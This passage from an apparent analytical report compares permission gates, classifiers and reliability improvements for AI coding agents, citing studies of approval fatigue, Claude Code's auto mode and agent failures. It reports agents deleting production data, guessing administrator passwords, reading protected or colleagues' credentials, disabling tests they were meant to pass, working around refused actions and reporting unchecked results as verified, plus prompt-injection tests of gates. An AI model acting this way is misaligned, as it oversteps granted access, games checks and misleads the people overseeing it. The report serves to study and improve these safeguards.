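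Carelessness among users is a more plausible problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises research in which people paid less attention to tasks they had handed to automation. But in *Safety Nudges* (2026), after chatbot users tried a tool that warned them about risky answers, 26 said they now checked answers more often when it was off, 17 about as often and two less often. These were self-reports, and a warning that explains a problem may teach people more than a gate that works silently.

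The effect would have to be large to cancel the benefit of a good gate. In the 500-step example with full coverage, error rates at routine steps would have to rise more than sevenfold. A gate may also encourage people to use agents more. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If that meant 25% more jobs, the expected harm would rise by a quarter, but it would take about 3.4 times as many jobs to return to the ungated level.

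### When to lower the average error rate

Lowering every error rate is the better choice if much of the hazard lies in routine steps or bypasses the gate. Suppose the example job grows to 5,000 steps but still has only four high-stakes ones. A gate with full coverage and an 80% catch rate then leaves a risk of 5.6%, while halving every error rate leaves 4.4%. Lowering every error rate is also better when almost every step is high-stakes, as for an agent that only makes payments, because the gate would have to check nearly everything.

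A better model alone can also reduce the risk substantially. In OpenAI's replay of its employees' tasks, severe misbehaviour was about 53% less common with Astra than with Sol. If destructive actions fell by the same proportion, a gate with an 80% catch rate would need about 75% coverage to match that reduction in the 500-step example. Better models also complete more tasks, which a gate does not achieve.

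Companies do not have to choose, because the two measures multiply. Cutting every error rate by r leaves 1 − r of the hazard, and the gate then removes its share of what remains. The fraction left is

(1 − r) × (1 − s × g × c).

Halving every error rate and adding the gate with full coverage together reduce the risk in the example from 4.42% to 0.65%, half the risk that remains with the gate alone.

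This calculation assumes that the gate catches the same proportion of the remaining errors. But as an agent improves, it may first stop making obvious mistakes, which a gate catches most easily. In the worst case, halving the errors at high-stakes steps removes only errors that the gate would have caught. The catch rate then falls from 80% to 60%, and the risk is 1.04% instead of 0.65%.

A gate can also make an agent look safer than it is. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that guardrails may suppress visible harm while the agent keeps attempting forbidden actions. A company that counts only actual harm won't notice these attempts until someone turns the gate off. Lowering the error rate reduces the attempts, so it still protects the company when the gate fails.

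### Spending a fixed review budget

A company that can't check every high-stakes step has to decide which checks to make. A check is worth more if an error is likely, if the error would cause a large loss, and if the reviewer would probably catch it. It is worth less if it takes a long time. The expected loss prevented per minute of checking is therefore

chance of error × loss × catch rate ÷ minutes.

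The table applies this to four invented actions.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Catch rate | Minutes | Loss prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code edit in development | 10% | $5 | 80% | 2 | $0.20 |
| E-mail to a customer | 2% | $1,000 | 50% | 1 | $10 |
| Deletion in production | 0.1% | $1 million | 80% | 10 | $80 |
| Payment to a supplier | 0.5% | $20,000 | 90% | 1 | $90 |

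A reviewer who started with the most likely errors would spend time on code edits and prevent almost no loss. The deletion has the largest expected loss, but payments come first because a reviewer can check ten of them in the time it takes to check the deletion.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula to decide which AI-written answers people should check. The researchers tested it on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Ranking answers by the risk of error or by the value of a review caught almost the same number of wrong answers. But ranking by value caught about 102 that the available evidence could correct, compared with about 43 when ranking by risk. The researchers decided in advance which types of error were easy to correct, so the size of the gain depends partly on their assumptions.

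Park and colleagues also point out that starting with the check that prevents the most expected loss per minute does not always prevent the most loss overall. Suppose a reviewer has ten minutes. One check takes six minutes and prevents $66 of expected loss, while two others take five minutes each and prevent $50 each. The first check prevents more per minute, but it leaves too little time for either of the others, which together would prevent $100.

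Zhang and colleagues compared ways of ranking agents' actions in their simulation, at the same computing cost.

| Ranking | Runs with severe harm | Average harm per run (score) | Actions needing human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| By chance of error | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| By consequence | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| By chance × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking actions by chance of error multiplied by consequence gave the lowest average harm, while ranking by consequence alone was best at preventing severe errors. Both took much more of people's time than ranking by chance of error. The researchers' own method, which also weighs the cost of each type of check, needed approval for only 8.7% of actions and left severe harm in 7.0% of runs. Adding a limit on the total risk in each run raised that to 11.8%. Once a run had reached the limit, the system checked low-risk actions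 near the end.

To use any such ranking, a company needs to know how often its reviewers catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known bad actions into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers stop. It also recommends capping each reviewer's workload and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds the cap.

Reliability engineers have long faced a similar problem in deciding which parts of a plant deserve the most attention. They use importance measures to help them focus reviews and improvements, as Rausand explains in *System Reliability Theory*. One common measure is Fussell–Vesely importance, which *A Hybrid Real-Time Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation* (2024) defines as the proportion of the total probability of system failure attributable to one event. The concentration share s is this measure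 applied to all the high-stakes steps together.

*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a standard reference written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines two further measures and recommends one of them, "risk reduction worth", for choosing improvements. Risk reduction worth is the factor by which the total risk would fall if a component never failed. Laitonen and Niemelä (2014), in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, give it as 1 ÷ (1 − FV), where FV is the Fussell–Vesely importance. Using the 500-step example's s of 0.89 as FV gives about 9, so even a perfect gate could reduce the risk in that example only ninefold.

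Vesely and colleagues recommend the other measure, "risk achievement worth", for deciding what to maintain most carefully. It is the factor by which risk would rise if a safeguard stopped working. For the gate with full coverage and an 80% catch rate, it is about 3.4, because losing the gate would raise the risk from 1.29% to 4.42%.

A company can't tell from a step's importance alone how much a check on it will help. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* notes that regulators sort reactor components into categories by importance and set special requirements for each category, without calculating how those requirements change the risk of core damage. Similarly, if a deletion accounts for most of an agent's hazard, sending it to a reviewer who approves everything removes none of that hazard.

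## How well gates work in practice

The usual gate for a coding agent has been a person who approves each command. Auto mode in Claude Code replaces that person with a classifier. Anthropic made it the default on most of its plans in August 2026 and published a comparison of the two gates to justify the change.

### People who approve every action

A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and they knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

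The testers caught the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it allowed. Adding the testers' review to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only slightly, to 943.

Testers also caught a smaller share of the dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Part of the drop may reflect which testers got that far, since those who quickly approve everything reach the 50th prompt sooner.

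In the 500-step example, the risk of a destructive action is 4.4% without a gate. If the gate covers all four high-stakes steps, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of destructive actions there lowers the risk to 3.9%, and a classifier that catches 89% lowers it to 0.9%. Late in their sessions, testers caught 5%, which would put the risk at 4.2%. A reviewer who had to approve all 500 steps would reach the 50th prompt after a tenth of the job.

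Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing to lose. A developer whose customers depend on the database might read the prompts more carefully. The study also didn't test people who see only high-stakes prompts, as they would if only a few high-stakes steps were gated.

Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so this rate alone is weak evidence that they approve carelessly. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that people examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to disagree with, such as a design they dislike, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure only a difference in care.

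This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Anthropic and Perplexity both identify it as a core weakness of approval prompts, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It affects careful people too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, perhaps because they use agents more.

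Fatigue also makes past approvals a poor guide to what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness rather than preference. A tool that learns from a user's approvals could therefore permanently allow actions that the user approved without paying attention.

Some prompts don't give even an alert reviewer enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Fewer prompts would help with the first problem but not the second.

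### Why people miss rare dangers

Gating only the high-stakes steps means that a larger share of the prompts a reviewer sees involve destructive actions. In the 500-step example, a reviewer who approves every step sees a destructive action about once in 11,000 prompts, compared with once in 100 for a reviewer who approves only the four high-stakes steps.

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), which started this line of research, found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found a similar rise, from 10% to 31%, when targets became rare.

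The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 together, half of them with cancer. According to the news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

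*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox et al., 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not measurably change. The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which may indicate publication bias, and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

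The finding about feedback may apply to gates, because a reviewer who approves a command usually sees the agent carry on without trouble, which suggests that the approval was correct. After seeing this hundreds of times, the reviewer could become more inclined to approve.

Most of these experiments used targets that appeared 2% to 5% of the time, far more often than one in 11,000. The closest evidence comes from Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, which analysed millions of trials from a game in which players look for illegal items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A rate of one in 11,000 is less than a tenth of that 0.15% threshold.

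Raising the share of reviewed actions that are destructive from one in 11,000 to one in 100 could therefore help a lot, but one in 100 is still the rare condition in the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If reviewers missed 30% of destructive actions at the four high-stakes steps, the risk in the example would be 1.7%, which is lower than the 2.2% from halving every error rate but higher than the 0.9% with the classifier. The 30% comes from that experiment and may not apply to permission prompts. Someone who searches an image may never look at the right spot, whereas a permission prompt puts the dangerous command in front of the reviewer.

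### Keeping reviewers alert

Psychologists have tried many ways to reduce these misses, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. The researchers instead scattered known targets among the real images and pointed each one out after the participant answered. In an experiment with 102 students, this raised detection of the real targets.

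The benefit was mostly limited to real targets that resembled the planted ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that companies plant bad actions in an approval queue to measure their reviewers. This might also make the reviewers more alert, but a reviewer who has practised on planted deletions may still miss an unusual payment.

Fleck and Mitroff let some participants correct their previous answer. These participants missed 4% of common targets and 10% of rare ones, a difference that was too small to be statistically significant in a group of ten. Many of the initial misses were hasty key presses that people noticed at once. If reviewers of agents make the same kind of slip, a short delay between approval and execution would let them withdraw the approval.

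Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. A person who wasn't thinking about the task won't notice the mistake, so a delay would not help much.

### Showing people only the risky actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing what happens when people are shown fewer prompts. Yan recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

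One group decided on all 18 actions. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to decide. The first group blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and the second blocked 53.9%. With 34 and 44 people in the groups, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that reviewing fewer actions improved people's judgement.

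The experiment was a weak test of the effects of fatigue and rarity. Eighteen prompts are too few to tire most people, and excessive actions were not rare, making up 39% of the prompts in the first group and 70% in the second. Some people may also have wanted the excessive actions they approved. For example, 88% of the first group let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many people would welcome even without having asked for it.

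Nobody has yet tested human reviewers who see only a few high-stakes prompts during a long job, when about one prompt in 100 involves real danger. Cuadron and colleagues ran experiments that asked for confirmation only before changes, but they used a language model to play the user.

### How auto mode checks an action

Auto mode now affects a large share of Claude Code's users. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. In its engineering article from March 2026, Anthropic describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

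1. Claude Code lets the action through if it uses a tool that can't change anything, such as one for reading or searching files, or if the user has specifically allowed it. Auto mode ignores any rule of the user's that is broad enough to allow arbitrary code.
2. It also lets through edits to files inside the project folder.
3. Every other action goes to the classifier, a language model that first answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
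4. If the first answer is to block, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. A separate filter scans web pages, files and other tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This keeps the agent from passing its mistaken beliefs to the classifier. When Anthropic added the explanations and results back, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

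Leaving them out also means that if the agent cancels a computing job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Anthropic has since added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

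### The classifier's error rates

The engineering article reports tests on three sets of actions. The table shows the error rates after the yes-or-no answer alone and after the whole process.

| Actions tested | Number | Type of error | First answer only | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
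| Artificial data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look makes the gate less safe but much less disruptive. In a 500-step job, the first answer alone would block about 42 harmless actions, while the whole process blocks about two. Users would probably switch off a gate that interrupted them 42 times.

Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the gate would block roughly 60 harmless actions for every dangerous one it stopped, because the agent in the example attempts a destructive action at a high-stakes step in about one job out of 25. If every block went to the user, the user would soon learn to override them. Auto mode partly avoids this problem by sending blocks back to the agent first.

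The 17% figure is the most relevant to destructive actions because it comes from actions Claude really attempted. It is also the least certain, since it corresponds to about nine misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they can't include damage that nobody noticed.

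In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) and the agent tries to force-push, the classifier treats the request as permission. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for a similar action. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm.

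This kind of miss is hard to eliminate because the user's intent isn't clear from the command. A rule can identify every force push, but only the user knows whether "clean up" was meant to include one. Anthropic concludes that auto mode is a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off, and arguably a step back for anyone who checks every action. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, though in light of the tester study, how well that works depends on how carefully they review.

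### Comparing real sessions

Tests with planted commands can't measure how much harm a gate prevents in daily use, so for its August article Anthropic had a model grade real sessions from May and June 2026 on its scales for harm and authorisation. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity that Anthropic checked.

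But the comparison covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to share their data. The result would be misleading if the system flagged manual and auto mode sessions at different rates. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions. Harmful sessions would then make up about 0.06% of all sessions in each mode, and auto mode would have prevented no harm. If the system instead flagged manual sessions at a higher rate, auto mode would be better than it looks.

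Users also chose their own mode. Some may have approved each command by hand because their work was dangerous, which would raise the harm in manual sessions for reasons unrelated to the gate. The figures agree with the tester study but are weaker evidence.

### Tests with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026), published in April, was the first independent test of auto mode. It examined 253 actions that changed something, taken by an agent on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project folder.

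Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% to the different tasks. Anthropic collected actions that had struck someone as wrong, whereas Ji and colleagues wrote requests that left it unclear what the user had authorised, which is what the classifier is worst at judging.

Missing coverage explains only part of the 81%. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that reached it. The two rates imply that about 64% of the unsafe actions reached the classifier (the coverage, g) and that it stopped about 30% of those (the catch rate, c), or 19% of all unsafe actions. Full coverage with the same catch rate would raise the overall share stopped to 30%. The same coverage with the 83% catch rate from Anthropic's test would raise it to 53%.

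The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the safe actions that reached it, a slightly higher rate than for unsafe ones. It barely distinguished between them on these tasks, so making it stricter would mostly have added false alarms.

People might also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had a language model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labeled 45 of the actions safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. A language model is only a stand-in for people, but the result suggests that a gate's miss rate on ambiguous tasks depends partly on who labeled the actions.

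### Later tests

Anthropic has changed auto mode since April, partly in response to attacks devised by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Across Apollo's artificial attacks, the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied.

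Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether planted instructions could make coding agents do serious harm. No attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with the gate off, so this result shows little about the gate's effect. The effect is clearer for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review, a reduction of about 69%.

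*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative later test. The researchers ran auto mode on 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, with a model from another company as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without a gate. Since neither model was Anthropic's, this tests the design of auto mode, not the product people use. The ungated agent also ran in a different program, which may explain some of the difference.

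A follow-up test used 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run one of the project's own tools, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Of these tasks, 71.6% ended in harm without a gate, and 62.7% did with auto mode. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command, so a reviewer who reads only the command can't tell which one is harmful.

The researchers' own gate, Caper, checks what a command does by running it in an isolated copy of the project without network access. It records the changes and sends a short report to a second model. If that model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and sends the agent the reason. When the researchers put Caper into Claude Code in place of the classifier, with the same two models, harm on SABER fell by about a third, to 10.0%. On the new tasks it fell from 62.7%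 to 6.9%.

The report mattered more than how strict the reviewer was. The gate blocked only 1.0% of the harmless twins with the report, compared with 61.8% without it. Asking the model to predict the effects from the project's files prevented about as much harm as observing them, but it also blocked 61.8% of the twins.

The researchers designed the new tasks around effects that the command does not reveal, which suits Caper, so the smaller gain on SABER is probably a better guide to other work. A trial run can't contain an effect that leaves the copy, so the network has to stay off or connect to a simulated service. Still, this kind of gate would have helped in the Replit reconstruction, where the command only ran the project's tests, if the copy had included the shared database.

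### Fixed rules, narrower permissions and delayed deletion

A company can also protect itself without anyone judging each action. A fixed rule blocks certain actions whatever the reason. Narrower permissions remove the access an action needs. Delayed deletion keeps data for a while after the agent deletes it.

Suppose two of the four high-stakes steps in the 500-step example are deletions in the live system, and the other two are an e-mail and a payment. The table shows how each measure would work on its own.

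| Measure | What it changes | Risk of lasting damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 4.4% |
| Rule that refuses live deletions | Catch rate of 100%, but coverage of only 50% | 2.5% |
| Credentials without access to live data | Two high-stakes steps in place of four | 2.5% |
| Delay, with nine in ten wrong deletions noticed in time | Loss from a wrong deletion | 2.7% |

The results are similar, but the measures fail in different ways.

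A fixed rule is very reliable for the actions it names but does nothing about the rest. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) placed a simple filter between coding agents and a simulated service. Agents tried to send forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. Written instructions in the project did not prevent every attempt. Three of the five steps occurred without the instructions and two with them, too few to show whether the instructions had any effect. Dhuri decided beforehand which requests were forbidden, so the test shows that the filter enforced its rules but not whether a company would choose the right ones.

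A rule also depends on correctly recognising the actions it covers. Yan tested a language model that sorts tools into categories such as deleting or spending, so a user could forbid a whole category. A ban based on its sorting would have missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of the tools it should have allowed. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the misses to 11%.

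Some fixed checks test whether a command is well formed. The checker in *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) caught 95.8% of invalid commands, with false alarms on 10% of valid ones. Its two simplest checks, for correct syntax and for whether the named program exists, caught half of the errors with no false alarms. Checks like these prevent accidents from garbled commands, but a correctly written command to delete the wrong database passes all of them.

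People may also hesitate to set firm rules. Yan asked a third group to set rules in advance for when the agent could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data. The options were always, never or only after asking, and people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The share of excessive behaviour this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action. Its members personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

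Narrower permissions reduce the number of high-stakes steps, m, so there are fewer steps where errors have to be caught. If the PocketOS token had only been able to manage web domains, as Crane believed, the agent could not have used it to delete the volume. In the example, the restriction also lowers the concentration share s from 89% to 80%, because more of the remaining risk lies in routine steps. Adding a classifier that catches 89% of the errors at the two remaining high-stakes steps reduces the risk to 0.7%.

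Restricting an agent's access is impractical when the job requires that access. An agent that has to clean up old production data, for example, needs permission to delete some of it. Users also tend to give agents more access than the job needs. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written standing rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% had rules that amount to nearly the same. Under manual approval, such rules let the most dangerous commands run without review, which reduces coverage.

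Delayed deletion reduces the loss, L, but not the agent's error rate. It is the least burdensome of the three because it blocks no legitimate work and doesn't require anyone to understand the command when it runs. Its value depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If people noticed only half of the wrong deletions within Railway's 48 hours, the risk of lasting damage in the example would be 3.5%.

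A delay or an undo function also doesn't help with the e-mail or the payment. Wu, Chen and colleagues tested a system that shows the agent its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. Harm on SABER was 21.2%, slightly more than the 19.7% without any gate, which they attribute to the fact that nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it. A gate for such steps has to act before the action runs.

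## Errors made before the high-stakes step

A gate checks an action just before it runs, but the mistake that led to a bad action may have happened hundreds of steps earlier. If agents usually go wrong while reading files and making plans, much of the risk attributed to the high-stakes step, where the damage appears, would come from earlier routine steps. Making agents more reliable at those routine steps would then matter more than the case for gating suggests.

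The loss of the DataTalks.Club database shows how an early error can lead to serious damage. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026), Alexey Grigorev describes using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform records what already exists in a state file. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform began to build a second copy of everything. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied an archive from the old computer for comparison.

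The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then said that deleting the duplicates through Terraform would be cleaner, and ran `terraform destroy`. The command deleted a database holding two and a half years of coursework. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop, while Grigorev stresses the unpacking of the archive, both of which happened before the agent ran the command.

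### Where failed runs go wrong

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the errors in 95 failed runs back to their origin. The runs came from six multi-agent systems working mostly on research questions. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the whole record and picked the earliest error that contributed to the final failure.

In the 88 runs from the larger of the study's two collections, this error came a median of 18% of the way through the run. Human annotators had already labelled a decisive step in each run, meaning one whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude picked the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where it picked an earlier step, a plan or a list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agent acted on it at the step the annotators had labelled.

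The agents often had the information they needed to notice the mistake. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, an agent had received this evidence and no agent acted on it. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents noticed a problem, they typically made a new plan based on the same false belief.

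Claude also judged which safeguards would have detected the error and been able to act on it. The table shows some of them.

| Safeguard | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again | 43% |
| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
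| Rules enforced while the agent runs | 32% |

Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the error came from a plan, an instruction or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

These percentages are judgements made in hindsight. Claude knew that every run had failed, which makes the important evidence easier to pick out. Nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place, and the researchers report no check of Claude's labels by human annotators beyond the comparison with the decisive steps.

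Human annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* examined 486 failed runs in customer service and coding, and often found the critical error later, in the middle or late part of a run. Agents in these tasks spend a long time gathering information before they decide anything, which may explain much of the difference.

Most of these errors were mistakes in reasoning about information the agent already had. Among critical errors whose type annotators agreed on, reasoning errors made up 60.7% in customer service and 57.1% in coding. In one airline case, the agent made its mistake when it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight for an extra $152, although its instructions required the same cabin class on every flight in a booking. Two steps later it submitted the change, which was the step that could have cost the customer money. The system priced both flights as business class, at $725, and the payment failed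 because the customer's gift card did not hold enough.

Coding agents make similar mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble came at a median of about step 16. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. One agent tried to enter a project folder, assumed it had succeeded because it saw no error message, and built a whole website in the wrong place.

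All three studies measure task failure. None of the runs in Wang, Wen and colleagues' sample had a harmful effect on an outside system, so the sample can't show how often a false belief leads to a destructive action. It does show that agents can hold such beliefs for much of a run.

### Arriving with a false belief and acting on it

The conditional error rate at a high-stakes step, p_i, can be split into two factors. Let b be the chance that the agent arrives with a false belief that makes a destructive action look right, and let a be the chance that it then takes the action. If all its destructive actions come from such beliefs, then

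p_i = b × a.

If an agent reaches a high-stakes step with a false belief 10% of the time and acts on that belief in 10% of those cases, its error rate at the step is 1%. If a developer halves the early errors that produce the belief, the agent holds it only 5% of the time and the error rate falls to 0.5%, even though the agent is no more careful at the step itself. The agent's average reliability therefore affects its error rate at high-stakes steps.

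These earlier errors affect the choice between gating and improving the agent. In the 500-step example, halving only the destructive errors at routine steps lowers the risk from 4.42% to 4.18%. Halving the false beliefs that arise at those steps instead would lower it to 2.47%, close to the 2.23% from halving every error rate. This calculation assumes that each of the four high-stakes steps depends on a separate belief and that every destructive action at those four steps results from a false belief.

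The last assumption is too strong for overeager actions, because an agent can understand a situation correctly and still exceed its permission. If a′ is the chance of a destructive action without a false belief, the full formula is

p_i = b × a + (1 − b) × a′.

With b and a at 10% and a′ at 0.5%, the error rate is 1.45%. Halving b lowers the rate to about 0.98%, a reduction of about a third instead of a half.

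An agent can also lower b by correcting its false beliefs before the high-stakes step. In a sample of 50 failed runs, *TRAJDEBUG* reports 331 errors besides the critical ones, and the agents later repaired 62% of them. If an agent forms a dangerous false belief in 26% of jobs and corrects 62% of those beliefs in time, it reaches the high-stakes step with a false belief in about 10% of jobs. Raising the correction rate to 81% would halve b, even if the agent formed false beliefs just as often.

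Improving average reliability does not always lower b. Zhao and colleagues attribute 57.9% of decisive errors to ignoring or misusing available information and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or ability. An agent that learns to use an unfamiliar programming library will complete more tasks, but it may be just as likely as before to mistake a live database for a test copy.

### Obstacles that create high-stakes states

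Some high-stakes states arise only because something has gone wrong. The PocketOS task became dangerous only when the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to get past it. Someone listing the task's high-stakes steps beforehand would not have included deleting a volume.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created obstacles like this. They took 102 repair tasks that coding agents could solve and added faults, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Each agent had 80 steps. When only outside help could restore progress, agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 33.5% they continued until they ran out of steps.

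Some agents tried to guess administrator passwords, read protected credentials or disable the tests they were supposed to pass. Every such request that Chen and colleagues detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Most of these requests would not destroy anything by themselves, though reading a credential can enable a later destructive action.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes the same tendency. Agents treated a file permission error as a problem to solve, and when obvious fixes failed, they looked for more inventive ones. Some used a colleague's credentials, often after acknowledging that these came from another account. In one run, an agent switched accounts after reasoning that doing so might be risky.

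Obstacles therefore raise m, the number of high-stakes steps. In the 500-step example, a job with no high-stakes steps has a risk of 0.5%. Suppose the agent meets an obstacle in one in five of these jobs and responds with a destructive workaround in 4% of those cases. The average risk rises to about 1.3%, although the tasks are the same.

Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop can prevent some of these states. Chen and colleagues added a tool for asking a person for help, with instructions on when to use it. The share of runs in which the agent made an unsafe request after it had enough evidence fell from 3.89% to 0.68%, and the share that ran out of steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool did little for one model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely used it. The tool also led to a few requests for help on tasks where a retry would have worked.

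An agent can also treat a gate as an obstacle and respond to a refused delete command by trying to delete the same data another way. Anthropic therefore has auto mode include an instruction not to work around the block when it refuses an action.

### Why a late check can still work

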